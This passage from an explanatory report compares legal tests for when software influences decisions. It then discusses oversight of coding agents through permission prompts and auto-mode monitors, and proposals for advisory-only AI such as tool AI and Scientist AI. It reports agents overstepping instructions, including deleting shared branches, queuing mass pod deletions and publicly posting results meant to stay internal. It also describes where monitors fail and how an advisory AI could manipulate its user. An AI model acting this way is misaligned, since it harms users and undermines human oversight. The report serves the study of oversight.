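The difference may be smaller in practice. Colorado's Standard 2 concerns whether the decision-maker reviewed other information, understood it and had authority to act on it, which is close to California's definition of human involvement. A business that could prove human involvement in California would therefore have much of the evidence needed to rebut the presumption in Colorado. It would also have to show that the output carried little weight next to that other information, which California does not require.

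California's rules also cover fewer organizations. They apply only to businesses above certain size thresholds, such as processing the personal information of 100,000 consumers or households a year, while Colorado's act has no size threshold and includes non-profits. But California requires more of the businesses it covers. Before using the software, they must explain how it works and what part any human plays. They must also generally let people opt out or appeal to someone who can overturn the decision, with exceptions for some uses in hiring and admissions.

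### The EU AI Act looks at intended use

The EU's AI Act lists uses of AI that it treats as high-risk, and developers and users of high-risk systems have extra duties, such as keeping documentation and arranging human oversight. One listed use is evaluating whether people are creditworthy. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, including because it does not "materially influence" the outcome of decisions. The phrase is almost the same as Colorado's, but the exemption is available only to systems intended for one of these purposes:

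- a narrow procedural task;
- improving the result of work a person has already completed;
- detecting patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- preparing for an assessment.

Two of these depend on the person finishing before the software runs. A program that checks a teacher's finished grades for inconsistencies has less chance to shape them than one that proposes the grades. Colorado's Standard 1 applied the same idea by counting a judgement recorded before the output appeared.

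A system that profiles people can't use the exemption, whatever its purpose. Predicting whether an applicant will repay is profiling, so software that does this to judge creditworthiness for a lender is always high-risk, even if every loan officer ignores it. The SCHUFA ruling, in contrast, depended on how heavily lenders relied on the score.

This makes the AI Act easier to apply than Colorado's act, since a developer can classify a system by its intended purpose without studying how each customer uses it. It also makes the AI Act less precise, because a summary that leaves out half an applicant's income may greatly influence a decision, while a predictive score that no one consults has no influence.

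The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation on 19 May, set out how the Commission interprets Article 6. They give examples of systems that should and should not count as high-risk. The Commission does not regard these examples as exhaustive and may update them.

### The FDA test for clinical software

US medical device law applies a different test, based on whether a professional can check the software's reasoning. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, the software must give recommendations to a health professional, must not analyse medical images or certain other signals, and must let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the recommendation itself.

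In its 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted "recommendation" narrowly. Software that listed treatment options for a doctor to consider could be exempt, but software that gave a single specific output or directive was a medical device. In revised guidance of January 2026, the FDA said it did not intend to enforce the device requirements against software that gives only one recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, as long as it meets the other conditions. The statute did not change, so this is an enforcement decision and not a new exemption.

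Under the old position, a developer who wanted to stay exempt could have a reason to display a drug that no doctor should choose. For example, if a patient was allergic to all but one of the suitable antibiotics, displaying a second drug would have made the output look less like an order without giving the doctor a real choice.

Counting options is a weak way to measure influence. A doctor may take the top item from a list of five without reading the rest, and she cannot choose a treatment the list omits. The requirement that she be able to review the basis for a recommendation is more useful, because it addresses the imbalance of information that makes deference sensible in Aghion and Tirole's model. But the requirement covers only the software, so it can be met even when the doctor has only a minute to read the reasons on the screen.

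### One loan tool in four configurations

A lender receives 400 applications a month and can set up the same tool in four ways.

A tool that summarises loan files copies each applicant's income, debts and missed payments onto one page. It makes no prediction, and a loan officer decides each case after checking the original documents.

**Ranking applicants.** The tool sorts all 400 by their predicted chance of repaying. The officer still reads every file and decides each case.

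The system shows the officer only the 250 applicants above a cut-off and hides the other 150. At the end of the month, she refuses those 150 with one click, without opening any of their files.

**Sending refusals.** The tool emails refusals to the 150 applicants below the cut-off without waiting for anyone.

The table applies the wording of each test to these arrangements. No court or regulator has ruled on them.

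| Configuration | Do-nothing test | Colorado, with the October draft rules | California | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summarises files | Recommending | Excluded | Not covered | Exempt as preparation |
| Ranks applicants | Recommending | Presumed covered if the decision fits the ranking, but the lender can rebut this | Not covered | High-risk |
| Hides those below a cut-off | Recommending | Covered for the hidden applicants, unless the lender rebuts the presumption | Covered for the hidden applicants | High-risk |
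| Sends refusals itself | Acting | Covered | Covered | High-risk |

The four tests draw the line in three places. The do-nothing test separates only the tool that sends refusals from the rest. California draws the line between ranking and hiding, because the officer never considers the 150 hidden applicants and her click does not count as human involvement. Colorado and the EU draw it between summarising and ranking.

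The ranking tool shows the differences most clearly. If the officer gets busy and stops reading after the 250th file, California's rules now cover the refusals of everyone further down, even though the software has not changed. In Colorado, the lender can no longer rebut the presumption for those applicants. The EU result stays the same because it does not depend on her diligence.

Colorado's presumption is hard to apply to a ranking with no cut-off. Refusing the applicant ranked 395th is clearly consistent with the tool's output, but it is less clear whether refusing the one ranked 200th is, because a position in the middle of a list is neither a yes nor a no. If every refusal counted as consistent, the condition would be meaningless, so the lender might have to compare the applicant's rank with the number of loans it made that month.

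When the tool hides applicants, the lender could try to rebut the presumption by pointing to another rule that decided the same cases. For example, it might have a written policy of refusing anyone whose debts exceed half their income. If 60 of the 150 hidden applicants were over that limit, the lender could argue that the score made no difference to their outcome. The other 90 would have a stronger claim that the score affected theirs.

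Crenshaw wants Colorado to go further and exclude tools that only apply thresholds set by people, arguing that such tools exercise no discretion. The ICO took a similar view of "kill questions" in recruitment. The argument is stronger for a limit on debt, which an applicant can understand and check, than for a cut-off on a predicted chance of repayment, where the software's prediction determines who falls below the threshold even though a person set it. Under the do-nothing test, a tool that sends refusals is acting whichever kind of threshold it applies.

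The comparison leaves out exemptions that particularly affect lenders. California's privacy law does not apply to personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal law on financial institutions' customer data, so its rules would not cover much ordinary consumer lending. Colorado's law covers loans but lets lenders use the notices they already send under federal credit law if those notices also contain what the state requires.

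### The case for broad and narrow tests

Supporters of a broad test can point to evidence that recommendations change decisions even when people are free to disagree. Participants in the University of Washington hiring experiment could read every résumé, but their choices largely followed the software's bias. The few minutes they spent with the résumés might well count as review and analysis. A law that stops applying once someone has looked at the file would not cover this influence.

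A broad test is also harder to evade. If human involvement exempts software from the law, a business can add a reviewer and argue that her review is thorough enough to qualify. A regulator would then have to examine her work before it could establish that the business had any duties under the law.

Business groups reply that a broad test covers routine tools. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) calls Colorado's threshold significantly lower than California's and warns that an unclear standard could disrupt ordinary commercial and employment operations. Most office tools have some effect on some decision. A small landlord who uses a screening score as one consideration among several could have to prepare notices, answer data requests and keep records for three years, even if the score never changed a decision.

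Crenshaw adds that the presumption weakens the incentive to have people review decisions, since a business that pays for a careful review may get the same legal treatment as one that does not. This is a serious objection to a presumption that businesses cannot rebut. It is a weaker objection to the October draft, under which a careful review was good evidence for the business. But a business would need that evidence for each decision, and many may find it cheaper to notify everyone.

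Universal notices would make the law less useful. An applicant who learns that every lender "may use automated tools" can't tell whether a tool mattered in her case. Narrower coverage would make each notice more informative, but some people affected by a recommendation would no longer receive one.

How broad a test should be also depends on what the law requires when a tool meets it. Colorado's broad test mostly leads to notices and a chance of review, so covering a harmless tool adds relatively little burden. California combines a narrow test with a right to opt out or appeal, which would be a heavier burden to impose over a tool that didn't change the decision. The complaint about covering routine aids is strongest in the EU, which combines broad coverage of profiling with demanding duties. A legislature could reasonably require a notice whenever software ranks someone, and keep opt-outs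 for cases in which no human considered that person.

The quality of the notice matters as much as how many people receive one. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) required businesses to describe the roles of the tool and any human reviewers. In one of its examples, an employer tells a rejected candidate that it gave an automated score the same weight as the interviewers' scores, which is specific enough to question. In another, a tenant is told that an employee reviewed the automated score behind a security deposit, which could be true whether the employee recalculated the deposit or approved it at a glance.

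## Software agents that ask permission before acting

A lender has to reconfigure its loan tool before the tool can send refusals by itself, but a programmer can let a coding agent act without asking permission by pressing a keyboard shortcut in the middle of a task. A *coding agent* is a program built on a language model that writes software, runs commands on a computer and uses the results to choose its next step. Most of the usage data below come from the AI company Anthropic and concern its own coding agent, Claude Code.

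### From a proposed command to an executed one

When a user sets a task, the language model writes a request to use a tool, for example to read a file or run a command. In the manual setting, ordinary software around the model shows the user the request and waits. If the user approves, the software carries out the request and passes the output, including any error messages, back to the model. The model then writes its next request, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or the user steps in.

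A software agent that must ask permission before running a command only recommends. If the user turns off the permission prompts, the same model can write the same command, but the software runs it immediately, which makes the agent an acting system.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that in the manual setting, the agent asks for approval before it runs commands or modifies files. For example, the owner of an online shop might ask an agent to fix a bug that charges some customers twice and to clean up the duplicate orders.

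| Step | Does it change anything? | Can the owner undo it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read the payment code | No | Nothing to undo |
| Edit the payment code | Yes, a project file | Yes, if version control has kept the earlier version |
| Run the tests | Usually only temporary files | Usually, unless a test is connected to real records |
| Upload the fix to the team's shared code | Yes, for every colleague | Mostly, but colleagues may have copied it already |
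| Delete the duplicate orders from the live database | Yes, customers' records | Only from a recent backup |
| Email the affected customers | Yes | No |

In the manual setting, approving the tests takes the same click as approving the deletion, although the deletion can do far more damage. The instruction to "clean up" is also vague. In one example that Anthropic adapted from its log of internal incidents, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on the same code. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

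### A 97% approval rate

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company's earlier figure was 93%. Anthropic thinks the high rate suggests many users approve by reflex. The makers of Cursor, another coding tool, have the same worry. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak write that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts.

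But 97% is an agreement rate, and an attentive user could have the same rate. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 5 are dangerous and 25 are merely unhelpful. A user who reads every request and rejects those 30 approves 97%, as does a user who reads nothing and rejects 30 at random. The first user stops all 5 dangerous requests, while the second has a 3% chance of stopping each one.

Users refuse much more often when the agent shows them a plan for the whole task. They reject 39% of plans, which suggests they have not stopped paying attention altogether. Correcting plans may partly explain why users approve 97% of commands, since most commands that carry out a corrected plan should be sound. A plan also contains more to disagree with than a single command, and rejecting it is an easy way to ask for a better one.

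The 97% figure also excludes commands that ran without a permission prompt. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). A quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed.

### Interrupting instead of approving

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that experienced users let the agent run without manual approval more often, but also interrupt it more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. Users with about 10 sessions interrupt the agent in 5% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working to when it stops), compared with around 9% for more experienced users.

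Anthropic concludes that users change how they oversee agents as they gain experience. New users check each step before it happens, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users watch the work and step in when it goes wrong. This is plausible for software, because people can test code and compare versions before they release it. Someone who follows the whole task may also notice a mistake that no single command reveals.

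The Decoder, a technology news site, drew a more modest conclusion from the same data, that experienced users give agents more freedom but do not intervene much more often. Some of the added interruptions may replace rejections, since users who have turned off the prompts can no longer correct the agent by refusing a command. Users also interrupted mostly for mundane reasons. The most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

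Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the product's default at the time pushed new users towards approving each step. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start than people who gave up after 20.

### What happens when a command is dangerous

To tell these readings apart, researchers need to know what users do when a command is dangerous. Anthropic commissioned a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran.

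Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This is much better evidence of routine approval than the 97% figure, because here the right answer was to refuse. It probably overstates the problem for people working on their own projects, who have more to lose than paid testers in an artificial environment. The decline over a session is also hard to interpret if the testers who got through 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest.

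The study measured only approvals, so it does not test the claim that oversight has moved. A direct test would place a simulated harmful action in sessions that run without prompts, then record how often users interrupt and whether they do so before the action would have taken effect. It would also help to know whether people spend longer on risky commands than on routine ones, because a high approval rate is less worrying if they do.

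Anthropic compared the testers with *auto mode*, a setting in which software checks the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as risky. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%. It missed 6 that the testers had caught, and neither caught the other 110.

The advantage over a careful reviewer is less certain. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped its instructions, the check missed 17%. Those cases somewhat favoured human reviewers because they included actions that employees had refused. Anthropic conceded that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action.

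Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own setting, so people doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval.

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans. Users who want to approve each step, which was previously the default, now have to change a setting. In October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

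### Five levels of agent autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. The paper treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, so a very capable agent can have little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. It names five levels of autonomy after the user's role. The table applies these levels to Claude Code.

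| Level | Role of the user | Closest way of using Claude Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator: plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request | Asking for one small change at a time |
| 2 | Collaborator: shares the planning and the work, and can take over | Editing some files while the agent edits others |
| 3 | Consultant: gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads | Asking for changes to the agent's plan |
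| 4 | Approver: answers only when the agent is stuck or about to do something consequential | Auto mode |
| 5 | Observer: watches, with an emergency stop as the only control | Bypassing permissions, although the user can still redirect the agent |

Manual approval of every command doesn't exactly match any of these levels. The agent usually does the planning, as at level 3, but cannot carry out a command by itself, as at level 1. A user who approves every command also sees far more requests than an approver at level 4.

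The levels also don't correspond to the distinction between recommending and acting. From level 2 up, the agent completes some steps without waiting for anyone. At level 4, it completes most steps itself and makes recommendations only on the few it refers to the user.

Feng and colleagues point out that an agent needing only a simple approval to do something risky may be about as dangerous as one needing none. The tester study gives this some support. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which helps organisations sort their agents by risk, adopts the five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. An organisation that relies on the level alone could underestimate the risk of an agent whose approver clicks through every request.

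Feng and colleagues propose measuring an agent's level of autonomy by testing it first without help and then with increasing user involvement, until it completes enough of its tasks. This test would measure how much help the agent needs, but not whether users notice when it does something harmful.

### A pricing experiment with advice and delegation

People do not always accept what software puts in front of them. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, compared advice with delegation in a laboratory market. They divided 300 participants equally into three groups:

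- one group set prices without an algorithm;
- one could choose to receive an algorithm's advice, which appeared already filled in on the screen but which they could overwrite in every round;
- one could choose to hand over all pricing to the algorithm for a whole game.

Each participant ran a firm that competed with one other firm. Sixty customers, each willing to pay up to 4, bought from the cheaper firm or split evenly if the prices were equal. If both firms charged 4, each earned 30 × 4 = 120 per round. A firm that undercut its rival by charging 3 won all the customers and earned 180. Participants played five games, each with a 95% chance of continuing after every round.

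The algorithm had played against other algorithms and learned to keep prices high. It charges 4 at first and drops to 1 if the rival undercuts it. Once both firms have charged 1 in the same round, it returns to 4. A rival that undercuts it and then charges 1 earns 180 + 30 = 210 over two rounds, less than the 240 from staying at 4. The firm using the algorithm loses far more, earning only 30 over the same two rounds.

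By the last game, average market prices were lower in both groups with algorithmic help than among participants without an algorithm. The researchers had expected both kinds of help to raise prices.

| Group | Average price, first game | Average price, last game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No algorithm | 2.52 | 3.12 |
| Advice available | 2.09 | 2.22 |
| Delegation available | 3.16 | 2.72 |

The result for advice is better supported than the result for delegation. In the last game, the difference between delegation and no algorithm was statistically significant in the main regression but not in a simpler test that compared the groups' ranks (p = 0.11).

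Participants were more willing to use the algorithm when they could overrule it. In the first game, 86% chose to receive its advice and 70% chose to delegate to it. By the last game, these shares fell to 77% and 47%. But those who received advice often did not follow it. They followed a recommendation to charge 4 in 50% to 79% of cases, depending on the game. When the algorithm recommended 1, they charged a different price in 32% to 43% of cases.

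These departures explain much of the fall in prices. After one firm undercut the other, the algorithm recommended a price of 1 until both had charged it, so a participant who refused to go that low kept the recommendation at 1 for longer. When both firms delegated, the price was always 4, but when both took advice from the same algorithm, it averaged around 2.5. Prices in the delegation group fell instead because many participants who kept control of their own prices repeatedly undercut rivals who had delegated, even though this reduced their own profits too.

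The group without an algorithm provides a baseline for measuring the advice's influence. The advice was meant to hold prices at 4, but in the last game prices were 0.9 lower with advice available than with no algorithm. Overriding the advice also reduced the firms' earnings. When both firms took advice, each earned about 69 per round, compared with 120 if both delegated. Customers benefited from the lower prices.

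Participants in the pricing study often departed from the recommendation, whereas programmers approved 97% of permission prompts, although accepting took little effort in both cases. The pricing participants had to judge a single number and saw their profit immediately after each round. A programmer sees a stream of mostly harmless commands and may not discover a bad approval until much later. This difference in feedback is a reasonable guess at why the rates differ, but the tasks differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

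### Speed, volume and irreversible actions

Having a person approve every step slows the agent down, which limits how fast mistakes can happen even if the person checks badly. At ten seconds per prompt, a user can approve at most 360 commands an hour. If one command in 1,000 is harmful and the user catches none of them, the agent runs about one harmful command every three hours at that rate.

Without prompts, agents can act as fast as the machine allows, so the number of harmful actions depends on how quickly people notice a problem. Suppose several agents together run 3,600 commands an hour with the same error rate. They will carry out 3.6 harmful commands an hour, or 18 if nobody checks for five hours. If someone checks every ten minutes and stops the agents as soon as they see a sign of a problem, there will usually be no more than one or two.

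A single command can also affect many things at once. In an incident Anthropic describes, Claude tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 *pods*, the units in which a computing cluster runs software, and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. Similarly, one set of rules in Michigan produced tens of thousands of fraud findings that the state later had to review.

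Interrupting an agent prevents only the steps it has not yet taken. This matters little when the agent edits a project file, since the user can restore the earlier version, but stopping the agent will not recall emails it has already sent to the wrong customers. Relying on interruption instead of approval is therefore reasonable for steps that users can undo, and much riskier for other steps.

Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible, or about 8,000 in its sample of nearly a million. Claude classified the actions, and some of them may have been simulations.

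Whether an action is reversible can also depend on how quickly other people respond to it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that an agent posted its results publicly after being told to post them only internally. The company quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the results and used them in their own work.

### Singapore's approval checkpoints

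Singapore launched a governance framework for AI agents on 22 January 2026, according to Conventus Law. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, which wrote the framework, warns that automation bias has become a bigger concern as agents have grown more capable. It advises organisations to require human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and to audit regularly whether this oversight still works. Fintech News Singapore gives payments as an example of an irreversible action.

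Anthropic opposes rules requiring a person to approve every action, arguing that they would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. This is compatible with Singapore's framework, which calls for approval only at selected points. In the online shop, the owner would approve the deletion and the email, and the agent would edit and test the code without asking.

Choosing the checkpoints is difficult. Feng and colleagues note that an agent may not reliably recognise which actions are consequential. A command to delete files looks much the same whether the files are temporary or the only copy of the shop's orders. An organisation can avoid relying on its judgement by listing the systems the agent may never change without approval, such as the live database and the payment account.

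Reducing the number of prompts would not be enough alone. Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, when they had seen few prompts. A checkpoint might work better if it showed the effect along with the command, so that the shop's owner, for example, would see that approval will permanently delete 412 orders. An organisation could test this by occasionally showing its staff a fake dangerous request and counting how many refuse it, which would also provide the regular audit that Singapore recommends.

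## Proposals for advanced AI that only gives advice

Approval prompts let a person stop an AI agent's actions one at a time. Some researchers have proposed a stricter limit for AI far more capable than today's. They would build it as a recommending system, which answers questions and gives advice but has no means of acting.

### Karnofsky's tool AI

Holden Karnofsky made an early case for advanced AI that only gives advice in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of a charity that worked on the dangers of AI. Karnofsky was then co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities. The institute expected a future AI to pursue some goal and wanted to work out beforehand which goals would be safe. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90%, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the theory behind this plan. He argued that complex plans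 usually go wrong when nobody can test them and learn from the results, but admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure.

Karnofsky modelled his alternative, *tool AI*, on Google Maps. The program scores possible routes and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes it can change the settings and get another. He argued that the program has no reason to trick her because it isn't trying to maximise anything through her choice.

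In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating from a set of data which action would best achieve some goal. The tool then reports that action, along with its likely consequences and the main alternatives, whereas the agent carries it out. Karnofsky thought that in most or all modern software, programmers could separate the calculation from the execution and leave the execution out.

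The do-nothing test makes the same distinction. Karnofsky also claims that a tool has no motive to deceive, but the test cannot establish this, because a system that changes nothing by itself may still give misleading advice.

Karnofsky also considered the objection that people racing for power would build agents anyway. He answered that anyone reckless enough to do so would be unlikely to slow down to apply a theory of safe goals, and that the remedy would be security measures to stop people from launching dangerous agents. This is a fair criticism of the institute, but it means that tool AI protects the world only if something else keeps people from turning tools into agents.

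### The difficulty of explaining a plan

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied that reporting a plan was much harder than Karnofsky made it sound. When the chess computer Deep Blue recommends moving a pawn, the full explanation is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If an advanced tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check that the protein will fold as predicted.

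A programmer could respond by telling the system to choose explanations that people understand. The system then has to choose by predicting how the user will react to each explanation, so the user's reactions become part of what it optimises. In an example that Yudkowsky repeated from an online discussion, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system tells him that he will certainly die soon, and he takes his own life in despair. This gets rid of the disease at no cost, and the prediction comes true because he believed it.

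*What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"* defends tools against this example. A well-designed tool would keep the choice of answer separate from the choice of how to present it, so nothing in the program would select words for their effect on the user. That works for a route on a map, which the driver can see in full. But a plan with a thousand steps needs a summary, so the system needs some way to decide which steps and side effects to show the user.

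Yudkowsky also doubted that advice is the natural form for software. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture without suggesting it to anyone first, because the benefit of asking wouldn't justify the effort. He accepted that sending a plan through a person might achieve something, but said he had made little progress in describing exactly what. The studies of bail judges and child-protection staff provide part of the answer, but they involved advice that is far easier to check than a plan from a superhuman system.

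### The pressure to let tools act

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents would replace tool AI even if it were safe, because they would be more profitable and more intelligent.

The economic argument is partly that human approval slows decisions down. If a person's check takes up half the time that a trading program needs for each decision, improving the software can at most double the speed of the whole process. A competitor who drops the check doesn't have this limit. People can also start to make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where players work with chess programs, the players at first chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later they chose among the programs' suggestions. By around 2007, according to Gwern, wins increasingly came from exploiting the humans' mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick.

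On intelligence, Gwern argues that a system learns more efficiently if it can choose what to examine next. For example, a medical trial that reviews its results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the patients a fixed-size trial would need. An agent can also choose only to answer questions, so in principle it should do at least as well as a tool, provided it can learn when acting doesn't help.

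But Gwern uses "action" broadly enough to include a neural network's choice of which part of an image to process, which changes nothing outside the computer. A system could make many such choices and still only recommend. Another counterargument is that large models get most of their ability from predicting a fixed body of data, so the most capable component of an AI system could remain a predictor even if people build agents around it.

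The economic argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on the broad definition. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an If Anyone Builds It article written to accompany a book on AI risk, also says that AI labs build agents because users want them. Claude Code's default changed from asking the user to approve each step to an automatic check, which is consistent with this demand.

An AI that only gives advice might even recommend that its user let it act. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the AI itself may be the most useful resource a user has. If she asks for the most effective plan within her means, the correct answer may be a plan that the AI carries out.

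### How Scientist AI would work

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an advanced system called *Scientist AI* that would resist this drift from the start. It would try to explain the world without trying to change it.

The design has two parts. A *world model* generates theories about what causes what, and weights each theory by how well it fits the data and how short it is. Each extra bit of length halves a theory's initial weight, so a theory 10 bits longer than its rival starts with 1/1,024 of the rival's weight. An *inference machine* then takes a question and a possible answer, and estimates the probability that the answer is true by averaging over the theories.

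Suppose two theories explain the evidence about a new drug equally well. One implies a 1% chance of serious harm and the other a 60% chance. A system trained in the usual way may settle on the first theory and report 1%. If the second theory is one bit longer, it has half the weight of the first, and the average is

2/3 × 1% + 1/3 × 60% ≈ 21%.

A doctor who sees 21% knows that the danger is still an open question, which the figure of 1% would have hidden.

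Scientist AI would also separate what people say from what is true. If its data contained the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", the system would record only that someone wrote it. It would treat the truth of the sentence as unobserved and estimate the probability that the sentence is true. An ordinary language model learns to continue text as people would, including people who are lying or mistaken.

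Bengio and colleagues envisage these main uses:

- helping scientists, for example by proposing the experiments most likely to show which of several theories is right;
- checking the actions that AI agents propose, as a *guardrail*;
- helping researchers find out whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent, and how.

As a guardrail, the system would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action breaks some plausible interpretation of its safety rules, and software would block the action if the estimate exceeded a threshold. By the do-nothing test, the guardrail is an acting system, like a credit score with an automatic cut-off, because the action goes ahead or stops without a person deciding. The proposal therefore includes more than advice. Its advisory component could also make autonomous agents safer to deploy, and so easier to run without human approval.

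The first guardrails would be adapted from existing language models. These models learned by imitating people, so they lack much of what is supposed to make Scientist AI safe. The long-term plan is to train a system from scratch.

### Why its designers expect it to have no goals

Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways of affecting the world, and goals. Scientist AI would have intelligence, but little ability to affect the world and no goals. They define a goal as a preference for one outcome over another. A chess program prefers winning to losing, but a program that only fits probabilities to its observations doesn't prefer some observations to others.

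They give several reasons to expect that training would not produce goals by accident. The system would learn from a fixed set of data, so it could never earn a reward by changing the world. It would keep no memory from one question to the next, which would make a long-term plan hard to sustain. And each question would have a single correct probability, so the system could not choose an answer based on the effects it would have.

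The last reason holds fully only for a perfectly trained system. A real neural network would only approximate the right answer, although the approximation should improve with more computing power. Questions that assume something impossible are also a problem, because any answer to them satisfies the training objective. The probability of *Y* given *X* is the probability of both divided by the probability of *X*, which is zero divided by zero when *X* is impossible. Bengio and colleagues propose that the guardrail reject such questions, along with those whose assumptions are extremely improbable.

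Bengio and colleagues also argue that a theory containing a hidden agenda would need extra bits to describe the agenda, and that each extra bit would reduce the theory's weight. But nobody knows how many bits an agenda needs, and if a simple one needs only a few, the penalty would be small. They acknowledge that this threat needs more research.

A user could also supply the missing goal. She could ask the system what someone should do next to make money, have software carry out the answer, feed the result into the next question, and repeat. The loop would be an agent, even though each reply would only be advice. The paper proposes guardrails against this and says technical measures would have to be combined with regulation and treaties.

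### The 2026 safety argument

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) later made the proposal more precise with a formal argument for the safety of the Predictor, the component that assigns probabilities.

Their main condition is that training must be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that developers may never reward or select a version of the Predictor for the effects of its answers. They couldn't, for example, release two versions and keep the one whose forecasts proved more accurate, because that might favour a version that had influenced events to match its forecasts. The Predictor could still forecast the effects of publishing an answer, but training wouldn't reward it for those effects.

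The central result is an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*.

The definitions of *R* and *C* group all possible Predictors into bands with roughly the same training error. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share in any band. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

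These numbers are only an illustration. The paper argues that *R* is small because a serious catastrophe would require many wrong safety judgements that fit together, such as approving every step of a plot while giving accurate answers elsewhere, and random errors rarely form such a pattern. It argues that *C* is small because nothing in training rewards that pattern. The inequality proves little by itself, so the case depends on whether these two arguments hold for a real neural network.

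The argument also does not cover harm from misuse, agents built around the Predictor, interactions among several Predictors, or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, such as a single confident medical error. The paper specifies what converting ordinary text into records of who said what must achieve, but does not supply a finished algorithm.

In September, *AI Safety* (2026) placed Scientist AI within a wider set of protections. For example, if an agent proposed installing a software patch, the Predictor could forecast the consequences, and independent checks and operational controls would guard against errors elsewhere in the system.

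### What a person can do with advice

The strongest argument for AI that only gives advice is that people have time to object before anything is done. *Tools versus agents* describes an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and comes up with one plan to kill everyone and another to cure all diseases. An agent that ranked the first plan higher would carry it out, while a tool would display both plans, and nobody would choose the first.

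Real dangers will rarely be so obvious, but people can do more with advice than accept or reject it. If a system advises a health ministry to close hospitals to visitors, the ministry could ask a second system, consult its own doctors, or try the policy in one town for a week. Each of these checks may reveal an error before it spreads.

These protections work only under some conditions. A second opinion adds little if both systems learned from the same data and make the same mistakes. Delay helps only if someone can find out more in the meantime, and it does harm when the advice concerns an epidemic. Gwern adds that the more people use and trust a tool, the less they check its answers. A ministry that can no longer judge the advice still formally makes the decisions but has little real control over them.

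### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Refusal protects people from a bad instruction, but it protects them less from a forecast, which can affect events as soon as people hear it. Perdomo and colleagues named this *performative prediction* in a 2020 paper. For example, Gwern notes that thousands of drivers act on an app's route advice, which changes the traffic the app was describing and can make everyone's journey slower.

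Let *p* be the forecast that someone publishes and *f*(*p*) what then happens. The forecast is accurate if

*f*(*p*) = *p*,

which mathematicians call a *fixed point*. Perdomo and colleagues apply the same idea to whole models. A model is *performatively stable* if it is still the best fit to the data that result from people's reactions to it.

Take a sound bank with 1,000 depositors. In a normal week, 50 of them withdraw their money whatever they hear, and 150 never would. The other 800 withdraw only if a public forecast of withdrawals exceeds their personal limit. These limits are spread evenly between 10% and 50%. With a forecast of 10% or less, 5% of depositors withdraw. Above that, each extra percentage point in the forecast adds two points to withdrawals, until they reach 85%. Between 10% and 50%, therefore,

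*f*(*p*) = 2*p* − 15%.

On Monday, a respected AI system wrongly forecasts that 20% of depositors will ask for their money this week. It updates the forecast each morning to match the requests so far.

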